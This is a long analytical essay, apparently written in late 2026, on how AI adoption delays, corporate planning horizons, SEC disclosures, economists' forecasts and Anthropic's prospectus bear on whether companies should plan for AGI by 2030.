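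Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now, so the record gives no such reason to bring forward forecasts of economic change. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that predictions of rapid improvement in AI have been correct, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Naam's data from inside AI companies show a similar gap between benchmarks and real work.

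The absence of a large effect from AI by 2026 is a weak test of timelines, because it is as consistent with a transformation in 2032 as with one in 2050. In Todd's review, the closest thing to a scored forecast of business adoption is the share of work tasks done with AI's help. The forecast was 4% and the actual share was 5.7%, a much smaller error than in the forecasts for mathematics and programming.

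## How long AI takes to change a business

AI changes a company's costs, customers and rivals when firms put it to work, which may happen well before AGI is demonstrated or long after. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose engineers had roughly doubled their output of code changes by April 2026, using models that few people would call AGI. A hospital might wait years for regulators, insurers and its own doctors to accept a system that already beats those doctors in tests.

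The delay between AGI's arrival and its effects on a company also lowers the chance that those effects fall within a plan to 2030. An annual hazard of 10% gives a 34% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If the effects take two years to reach a company, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2028 to affect it within the plan, and the chance of that is 19%. With a three-year delay, the chance is 10%. These figures don't include the effects of AI that falls short of AGI.

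### What holds companies back

AI has to connect with a company's existing software and records before it can do much of the company's work. At the software company, the gains were mostly in code repositories created since 2022, with almost none in older ones. He et al. don't establish why, but it may be because old software often relies on rules that nobody wrote down. Banks run many decades-old systems, so they would probably find integration harder.

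Reorganisation tends to take longer than installing the tools. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations and business models as well as new machines. Management also affects the pace. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption in Europe and the US is closely associated with how firms manage their staff and whether they actively encourage people to use AI. Without reorganisation, speeding up one stage of work can create a backlog at the next. A developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said he or she could produce five code changes a day, but that handling reviewers' comments and rerunning builds would then take ten times as much effort.

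The law makes somebody answerable for mistakes, which gives that person a reason to keep checking the AI's work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though this included chores such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the reasons doctors do not leave the decision to AI.

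Public institutions can be even slower to change. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though better technology exists and the consequences of failing to modernise are enormous and obvious.

Trust takes time because people build it from experience. Code reviewers interviewed for *Level Up!* found it hard to judge how closely to check a change when they did not know how its author had used AI. A company can immediately require authors to disclose their AI use, but reviewers still have to learn which kinds of AI work tend to fail.

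The price of computing power can also delay adoption. A system could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI at five times the cost of human labour, which is too much for most employers. If the price fell tenfold each year, the system would match the cost of human labour in about eight months. A shortage of chips could slow that fall, especially if AI developers kept much of the supply for their own research.

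### The argument for slow diffusion

In "AI as Normal Technology", the best-known case for slow diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. They divide it into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use those products, and finally organisations, laws and social norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research does little to speed up the last two.

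They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan's slides use radiology to show how widely forecasts of capability and forecasts of jobs can differ. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to radiologists being better than AI at any known skill.

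Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI, even AI that improves itself, would not remove these limits, because most of them lie outside the technology. In a footnote, however, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to that. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that claim harder to defend, although the finding has no direct bearing on hospitals or air traffic control.

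Critics can reply that a system able to do whole jobs would differ from electricity or the internet because it could do some of the adapting itself. It could work out the undocumented rules in old software, write the connections to a new system, test them and train the staff. A new company could also start with AI in most positions, so it would have nothing to reorganise. Its lower prices would then affect established competitors, however slowly they adopted AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI from their account of future work because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. Someone who thinks such systems are coming can therefore accept much of their account of the past and still expect faster change.

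The reply is strongest for integration and weakest for law, where AI could draft a regulatory application in an hour but a legislature or court would still decide when to change the rules.

### The evidence from software

AI has advanced furthest in software, so delays there are likely to be shorter than elsewhere. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI privately.

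They then measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that users can install. A "commit" is a saved bundle of changes, and a "pull request" is a request for colleagues to review changes before they enter the main program. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
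|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

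Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and that AI is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Suppose that the two inputs count equally and that human effort stays fixed. Multiplying the AI-assisted input by A then multiplies the stage's output by

(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Doubling the supply of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to review the code. If AI doubled both the supply of code and the amount reviewers could handle, output would double.

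The company in He and colleagues' study tried to relieve that constraint. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

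The company reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, doubling after roughly nine months of use. Working longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Each reviewer soon faced about twice as many pull requests, and within months of the announcement automated review covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat.

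This is some evidence that AI can remove a delay that AI created, and in months rather than decades. But it comes from a very favourable case, a company that put no limit on spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. They also measured code changes, which can double without any effect on sales. If people review code less carefully, any serious fault that results might take years to appear.

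Older findings are a poor guide to how much a firm will gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers, found that early AI code completion raised the number of finished tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among less experienced staff. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of only 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. At the company He and colleagues studied, seniority made no clear difference. The tools and measures of output differed between these studies, so a manager can't simply average the results.

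### How far AI has spread

In the United States, the number of people using AI at work is growing faster than the amount each person uses it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a national survey in which the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours people thought it saved them from 1.6% to 2.2%.

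*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but usually fewer than half do. Scores of how "exposed" a job is to AI explain only about half of the variation between workers, so a company cannot infer its own adoption from a published list of exposed jobs. Employers also don't always benefit from the time saved. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* mentions "dark leisure", in which employees who finish early do something else at work because they have little reason to tell anyone.

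*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast that AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That is within reach. The share will be roughly 17% by the middle of 2030 if it keeps growing at its recent rate of about 28% a year, or about 11% if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year. At today's ratio of time saved to time assisted, reaching 18% would save about 6% of working hours. Measuring assisted hours could miss the largest change, though, because it leaves out work that AI does without people.

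Spending suggests that AI is spreading faster than the surveys indicate. Benjamin Todd puts the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, after several years of very rapid growth. Customers rarely increase spending that quickly on something they don't use. But the total is still below 0.1% of world output, and revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit.

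Businesses also adopt AI faster as the price of a given level of ability falls, but the effect is limited because checking the AI's work doesn't get cheaper. In the earlier example of a $100 report, free AI would cut the average cost only from $45 to $40. Cheaper AI matters far more for work that needs long runs of an expensive model or that a second AI system can check.

### What economists expect

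*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Chicago Fed and the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a survey on what would happen to the economy if AI advanced quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location.

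In the "rapid" scenario, by the end of 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This is close to AGI plus capable robots. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The table shows median forecasts of annual US GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
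|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with AI of this kind by 2030, the economists expect growth no faster than in some earlier periods of American history, such as the years after the Second World War. The scenario specifies only what AI can do, so respondents could allow for slow adoption. Economists often cited slow adoption and the gradual effects of past technologies as reasons for modest forecasts.

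The two forecast periods could also miss a boom in the 2030s that had faded by 2045. The rapid scenario does not require AI to have the abilities it describes until the end of 2030, after the first period has finished, and the second begins 15 years later. Labour-force participation is a better measure of AI's cumulative effect by mid-century. Under rapid progress, economists expect it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attribute about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Without assuming rapid progress, they forecast 58.3%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

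The median forecasts are similar, but views vary widely. Under rapid progress, the median economist's range for growth in 2045–49 runs from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will exist, so the arrival of AGI would leave much of the argument unresolved. National growth is also a poor proxy for one company's prospects. A translation agency or a software supplier could lose most of its customers even if the economy grew at 3.5%.

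### When a company cannot buy the best model

Developers and governments can also withhold a model that already exists. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to selected partners. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

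The Commerce Department's 12 June export control order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was much more abrupt. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. It said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness (quoted in LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

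On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI announced its restricted launch of GPT-5.6 the same day. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

An eighteen-day delay is short compared with the years a reorganisation can take, but a company that had already moved its work to Fable 5 would have had to switch models without warning. Government customers faced a longer disruption. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Harris and Cho write that the dispute also made contractors cautious.

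Selective access could matter more than a general delay, because it gives some firms a lead over others. In July Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing CNBC, reported that the White House might gain a decisive say over which companies receive the most advanced models early. An official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that cooperation was voluntary. If such a system were adopted, a bank outside the approved group could still be waiting for permission to buy a model while its rivals used one to secure their software or cut their costs.

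## How far ahead companies and boards plan

A three-year plan that starts in January 2027 ends in December 2029, so it leaves out 2030, which a five-year plan would cover. Three years seems to be the more common choice, at least in what British companies tell their shareholders. Many of the same companies sign leases, loans and supply contracts that run well beyond 2030.

### What sets the length of a plan

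Annual budgets cover the financial year, while strategic plans commonly cover three to five years. Viral Tripathi had that longer range in mind when he complained in Board Agenda that generative AI had forced boards to rush their plans.

Some of the clearest figures on longer horizons come from the UK, where the Corporate Governance Code asks boards for a "viability statement". The directors choose a period and state whether they reasonably expect the company to keep operating and pay its debts throughout it. *Going Concern and Viability Statements*, a 2021 review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, covers 27 companies that made one. Twenty (74%) chose three years, four chose five years, two chose two years and one chose ten years. The sample is small and dates from the pandemic, so the exact shares may have changed.

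Most companies that chose three years did so because their budgets and strategic plans covered that period. The FRC considers this reason insufficient on its own. It wants boards to also consider when their debts fall due, how long their investments last and what stage the business has reached. It praises the housebuilder Vistry, which chose five years partly because its average development takes up to that long.

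Three companies in the sample had shortened their period because the pandemic made the future so uncertain. A board that is unsure about AGI might be tempted to do the same, but the business would still face the risk left out of its statement. The FRC points out that a "reasonable expectation" does not mean certainty, and encourages companies to give longer-term information with any necessary qualifications.

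Under the Code, directors should report first on the company's prospects, given its position and main risks, and then on its viability over a stated period, according to Mondaq's *The Financial Reporting Lab asks what is required from company disclosures*. A board could therefore discuss AGI in the first part even if its viability period ended in 2029. But companies told the Financial Reporting Lab, a unit of the FRC, that they worried such long-term discussion might go beyond the requirements and leave them exposed.

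Accounting rules also affect how far ahead companies forecast. When a company tests whether an asset is still worth the value in its accounts, it often has to forecast the cash the asset will bring in. IAS 36, the international standard for these impairment tests, limits detailed forecasts to five years unless management can justify a longer period. After that, the company normally assumes that cash flows grow at a steady or declining rate. Much of an asset's value can depend on that assumption. For example, if an asset brings in $100 a year forever and the company discounts future cash at 10% a year, 62% of the asset's value comes from cash received after the fifth year.

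The FRC found that some companies had detailed forecasts of more than three years for impairment tests but assessed their viability over only three. It could not see why they used the shorter period, and expects the viability period to be at least as long as the detailed forecasts. A board that already has a five-year forecast therefore has little reason to say that 2030 is too far off to consider.

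Pay can give executives a reason to look further ahead. Under the UK Code, companies should make executive directors wait at least five years before selling shares awarded as long-term pay, so a director who receives an award in January 2027 has a financial interest in the share price until at least January 2032. A short remaining tenure can have the opposite effect, because a chief executive who intends to retire in 2029 may never have to explain a lease that becomes useless in 2035.

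The table shows the last year that each horizon covers, depending on when it starts.

| Horizon | Length | What sets it | Starting January 2025 | Starting January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 1 year | Financial year | 2025 | 2027 |
| UK viability statement | Usually 3 years | Mostly the strategic plan | 2027 | 2029 |
| Strategic plan | 3–5 years | The company's choice | 2027–2029 | 2029–2031 |
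| Detailed impairment forecast | Up to 5 years | IAS 36 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Ten-year lease | 10 years | The contract | 2034 | 2036 |

Some management writers think even five years is too far ahead to plan. Ngwu and Onwe, of Lagos Business School, ask in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard whether the five-year plan is dead, now that political, economic and technological shocks arrive together. They report that 72% of leaders worldwide say geopolitics has disrupted their business, while only 26% use scenario planning. They do not name the survey behind the figures, so the 26% is a rough indication at best.

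The other surveys they cite suggest that leaders are struggling with the AI they already have. In a 2026 study by Harvard Business Impact, 44% of leaders felt confident about leading a technological transformation, down from 64% four years earlier. In a 2025 survey of Nigerian executives by BCG and Lagos Business School, 83% of firms expected to integrate generative AI within two years, but 63% were still exploring it or running pilots. Neither survey shows when these leaders expect AGI. But the drop in confidence is a reason for caution about Tripathi's plan to rebuild every system, which would need leaders who can manage a much larger transformation.

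### How 2030 moved inside the plan

When Tripathi called for "AGI 2030" strategies in July 2024, the end of 2030 was nearly six and a half years away. If a company had followed the advice in its next plan, starting in January 2025, a three-year plan would have run to the end of 2027 and a five-year plan to the end of 2029, so it would have needed a separate exercise to consider 2030. The end of 2030 is now about four years away, and a company with a five-year plan has to make some assumption about that year, whether or not it has considered AGI.

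Companies with three-year plans will start planning for 2030 later than those with longer plans. In a viability statement quoted by Ticker, a site that extracts data from annual reports, AstraZeneca's board chose to assess the company over the three years to 31 December 2026. If the board keeps to three years, its viability statement will first cover 2030 in the annual report for 2027, which the company would publish in early 2028.

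If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, a three-year plan has a 27% chance of including its arrival, whether the plan starts in 2025 or 2027. On the same assumption, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 has fallen from about 49% in July 2024 to 34% now, because more than two years have passed without it. A board that believed the 10% figure in 2024 but ignored AGI because 2030 was outside its plan was making a mistake, since that figure implied a 27% chance of AGI within the first three years.

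In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, which gives boards good reason to review their plans. A higher chance of AGI each year makes every plan riskier, including one that ends in 2029.

### Commitments that outlast the plan

In 2028, a board can replace a plan that ends in 2030, but it usually can't get out of a lease that ends in 2040 without paying the landlord.

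Suppose a company with a plan to the end of 2030 signs a lease in January 2027 that runs to the end of 2040. At a 10% annual chance, AGI has a 34% chance of arriving during the plan and a 77% chance of arriving during the lease. Under the expert panel's much later forecast, the chances are roughly 7% and 22%. Nearly half of the lease's risk falls within the plan's period in the first case, but only about a third in the second. A plan's end date is therefore more misleading for people with late timelines, because a larger share of the risk they expect comes after it.

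Other commitments last even longer. A company that promises a 30-year-old employee a pension for life could still be paying it in the 2080s. Factories can run for decades, and companies often borrow against them for much of that time. The FRC found that in some of the reports it reviewed, debts, contracts and planning periods ended at different times and the board did not explain how it chose its viability period.

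### AGI in company filings

American companies tell investors a lot about AI but almost nothing about AGI. In November 2026, the investment site The Motley Fool published Jack Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*. It counts uses of "AGI", "superintelligence" and three closely related terms in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, from January 2023 to 14 October 2026. The count includes only passages where companies were discussing their own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts.

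Only 29 companies had used any of the terms. Seven of them belonged to the S&P 500 or Nasdaq-100, two indexes of large companies that together have 515 members. In annual reports filed in 2026, 437 of the 515 (85%) mentioned AI, but only Meta used AGI language. Meta wrote in its January 2026 report that it was hard to predict when superintelligence might arrive, and that the company was investing now.

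Few companies used AGI language, but the number rose from two in the second quarter of 2025 to 11 a year later. Of the 29 companies that have used it, 21 first did so after June 2025. The large companies among them were all in technology, communications or consumer businesses, and none was a bank, drug maker, insurer or utility.

Some of the mentions Caporal counted have little substance. Amazon and AMD only repeated OpenAI's standard description of its mission in press releases, and Nvidia quoted the chairman of SoftBank in another. Twenty of the 29 companies used AGI language only in press releases or in documents offering shares or other securities. Press releases are a doubtful source on risk. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings of the type companies use to announce news, and found that about two-thirds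 were overwhelmingly positive.

Microsoft made a more substantive mention of AGI in an October 2025 filing, stating that its rights to OpenAI's models run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. A fixed year leaves much less room for dispute than the earlier trigger, the arrival of AGI. The rights also extend two years beyond a plan that ends in 2030.

Caporal found that 14 of the 29 companies described AGI as an opportunity or part of their strategy, and six described it as a risk. Meta did both. Companies' disclosures about ordinary AI also favored opportunity at first. According to CIO Dive, nearly a third of companies that mentioned AI in their 2022 annual reports discussed it only as an opportunity. By 2025 that share had fallen to 4%, and 78% discussed both opportunities and risks.

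### Why companies leave AGI out

A company's annual report to the SEC, called a 10-K, is supposed to be a thorough account of the business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) describes it as covering operations, finances and risks, typically in more detail than the glossier annual report sent to shareholders. Even so, for several reasons, the fact that 514 large companies left AGI out of their 10-Ks doesn't establish that they don't expect it to affect them.

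One reason these reports may say little about AGI is that companies write them with lawsuits in mind. CIO Dive quotes a warning that a company could face a shareholder lawsuit if it claims 20% cost savings from AI and doesn't achieve them. A prediction about AGI would be much harder to defend. SEC rules have also long discouraged companies from listing risks that could apply to any business, and the risks from AGI could apply to nearly every business.

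A company's filings can differ greatly from its chief executive's public views. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but Caporal found no mention of AGI in any of the 15 annual and quarterly reports that Nvidia had filed since 2023. Nvidia's lawyers may have thought the claim too vague to include, or Huang may have meant it less seriously than it sounded.

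A company may also describe the same risk in different words. JPMorgan Chase warned in its 2025 annual report that AI agents could take over more of its customers' financial decisions. A bank that believed this would have good reason to prepare for some effects of AGI, but Caporal's search would not count it.

The count is weak evidence of what boards believe. One company in 515, or about 0.2%, is the share of boards that take AGI seriously multiplied by the share of those boards that would say so in an annual report. If one in ten of those boards would say so, about 2% of all boards take AGI seriously. If one in a hundred would, about 19% do. Nobody has measured how willing boards are to mention AGI, so the count is consistent with either figure.

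Filings also tend to follow events. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most large companies began to warn investors only after their customers and rivals were using the technology. Asit Sharma, an analyst at The Motley Fool, expects a similar surge in warnings about AGI after a breakthrough settles what the term means.

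The count does support the narrower conclusion that by early 2026 almost no large American company had decided that AGI, under that name, was a specific enough threat to its business to require a warning. Most of the annual reports counted came out months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The reports due in early 2027 will be a better test, especially those from companies outside technology. Meilin Quinn, another Motley Fool analyst, is watching their risk sections for the same reason.

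### Anthropic's prospectus

AI developers have to address AGI more directly when they sell shares, because it is part of what investors are paying for. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, too late for Caporal's count. The prospectus might have added little to the count anyway, because Anthropic prefers the term "Powerful AI", which is not one of the five terms Caporal searched for. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Anthropic defines it as AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and expects it to run for weeks with little or no human help. That is close to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

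Anthropic presents its own use of AI as a commercial advantage. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Since April, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more each month than its staff costs, excluding share-based pay. The company told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in his newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calling AI that improves AI the core of the business plan.

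Anthropic's stated expectations changed during the sale. In the version of 2 November, it warned that it might be approaching a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. In the version of 10 November, it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that draws on Gizmodo. The policy applies if the company observes or expects a speed-up equivalent to doubling the usual pace of progress. Anthropic based the change on what it expected from future models, not on a new result. METR had published its own estimate of a doubled pace on 5 November.

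The space a prospectus gives to a danger is a poor measure of how likely the company thinks that danger is. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, including the possibility that new models arrive too fast for the company to test and safeguard them. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Warnings help to protect a company if investors later sue. The rest of the document is meant to sell shares, so Anthropic has a reason to make its prospects look good, and thezvi thinks it played down the dangers considerably.

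Anthropic has committed to payments as far ahead as 2045. In the 10 November version of its IPO filing, it disclosed $900.9 billion in leases and purchase commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one agreement with Amazon commits Anthropic to spending at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes this money, along with $111 billion to Google and $31 billion to Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage".

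A company that expected Powerful AI in 2027 would want a lot of computing power to run it afterwards, but so would one that simply expected many more customers for ordinary AI. These commitments therefore don't show when Anthropic expects Powerful AI, though they do show how much depends on continued growth. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter, though it also has $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that nearly half of the total, then $895.4 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. That leaves about $450 billion to pay after 2030, the last year of an "AGI 2030" strategy.

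## The argument for planning to 2030, premise by premise

A high chance of AGI by 2030 would not by itself give a company a reason to plan for it, because there might be nothing useful to do. The strongest argument for an "AGI 2030" strategy needs five premises:

1. There is a material chance of AGI, or something near it, by about 2030.
2. It would greatly change the company's market.
3. Preparing takes longer than the warning the company will get.
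4. Useful preparations exist now.
5. They cost less than the loss they are expected to avert.

The chance of AGI is the same whatever the company does. But a training course, a ten-year lease and a new accounting system differ in the time needed, usefulness and cost, so a board can accept the argument for one and reject it for another.

### The chance of AGI, or something near it

Forecasts of the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 range from roughly 7%, the expert panel's figure, to more than half. A sceptical director could object that nobody has a record of predicting AGI and that a range this wide is no basis for spending money. Sarma and colleagues respond that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Companies treat floods the same way. A "100-year flood" has about a 4% chance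 of happening over four years, lower than even the panel's figure for AGI.

The phrase "or something near it" is harder to assess because the probability depends on what "near" means. The Hornet's *Special Edition* splits AGI into four thresholds. It says AI has already met the first, the ability to reason and combine knowledge, but still has a long way to go on the second, acting in the world to produce results. If "near AGI" means reasoning, the chance of it by 2030 is 100%, but it has so far had little visible effect on output or employment. If it means doing whole jobs without help, the chance is lower, though the effect would be far larger.

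An adviser who uses a loose definition of AGI to argue that it is likely, and a stricter one to argue that it matters, has not shown that AGI is both likely and important under either definition. A board can avoid this by choosing one event, such as AI doing most of the company's desk work for less than its current wage bill, and using it throughout the argument.

### The effect on the market

Slow adoption is the main reason to doubt that AGI would change a company's market by 2030. The reply is that one competitor with much lower prices can change a market while the rest of the economy looks the same.

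Many executives expect something like this. Constellation Research's *CEOs take control of AI projects* (2026) reports a BCG survey in which about 90% of chief executives believed AI would redefine success in their industry by 2028. The survey asked about AI in general, though, and half of the chief executives thought their own jobs depended on getting AI right. *This revolution is happening in years, not decades* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dan Schulman, who runs the American telecoms company Verizon, expects AGI itself within 18 months of September 2026.

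A company can learn more from its own accounts than from these opinions. If desk work makes up 80% of a translation agency's costs, a rival that automates it cheaply could cut prices by more than half. At a quarry where desk work is only 10% of costs, a rival using AI would also have to automate the digging and the trucks to undercut it by much more than 10%.

BCG points out that even a business AI cannot imitate would suffer indirectly if many of its customers, or its customers' customers, lost their jobs. The quarry, for example, might lose orders from housebuilders while its costs stayed the same. The premise is therefore strong for the agency but uncertain for the quarry, which would be hurt only if job losses were widespread.

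### Warning time

If AGI arrives gradually, a company might be able to wait for it. Forrester expects AGI to arrive in stages that companies can track, so a company would encounter software that needs supervision before software that works with little oversight. Slow adoption also gives companies more warning, since years might pass after the first demonstration before a company loses its first customer.

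But outsiders may see the early signs late, as they did with the acceleration METR found in Anthropic's unreleased models. Companies can also ignore warnings. Paul Roetzer, who founded the Marketing AI Institute, fears another "ChatGPT moment", in which firms are surprised by something they had known for years was coming (Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why*).

Whether the warning is long enough depends on what the company needs to do. Writing rules for how staff use AI takes a few weeks, so a company loses little by waiting, but moving a bank's records off decades-old software takes years.

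A company can sometimes finish a slow project sooner by starting it later. In January 2024 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described a "wait calculation" for long projects such as writing software or a novel, which weighs beginning now against waiting for AI that would make the work faster (One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*). Suppose that rebuilding a company's systems takes three years with today's tools, and that better AI halves the time every year. A company that waited a year would then finish six months sooner than one that started now and kept using today's tools.

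| Choice | Finished after |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's methods | 36 months |
| Wait a year, then start | 30 months |
| Start now and adopt better tools as they appear | About 20 months |

Waiting is better than starting now only if the company would be stuck with the methods it started with, as it would be under a contract that fixes the software and the supplier for three years. Real rebuilds would probably speed up less than this, because much of the work is agreeing on what the new system should do.

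### BCG's wager

BCG offers the most direct challenge to the premise that useful preparations exist. In 2026 it told chief executives that they could not really prepare for AGI. Its view had changed since October 2024, when it presented AGI as the "next critical leap" in AI, according to *BCG report positions Artificial General Intelligence as AI's next frontier* (2024), an article on Consultancy-me.com.

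BCG first gives reasons to doubt that language models will become AGI. The supply of good public text is finite. Much recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that can be checked easily, which suits mathematics and code, but a company has to wait for market results to learn whether it is launching the right product. BCG also cites the difficulty of learning on the job, described earlier, and a possible shortage of power and chips for a training run that would produce AGI.

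Governments might restrict AGI even if developers built it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body with the power to approve the most advanced models before release. Later that month, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed it.

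If AGI by BCG's demanding definition did become widely available, BCG argues, any rival could copy a company's way of working, and no amount of planning or investment would help. BCG concludes with a version of Pascal's wager, named after the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. When the outcome is uncertain, the possible outcomes are vastly different and a choice is unavoidable, the leader should pick the option with the most value. Applied to AGI, the argument looks like this:

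| | AI stays jagged | True AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Company prepares for jagged AI | It grows by combining people and AI better than its rivals | Its knowledge work loses its value |
| Company does not prepare | It falls behind rivals that have the same AI | Its knowledge work loses its value |

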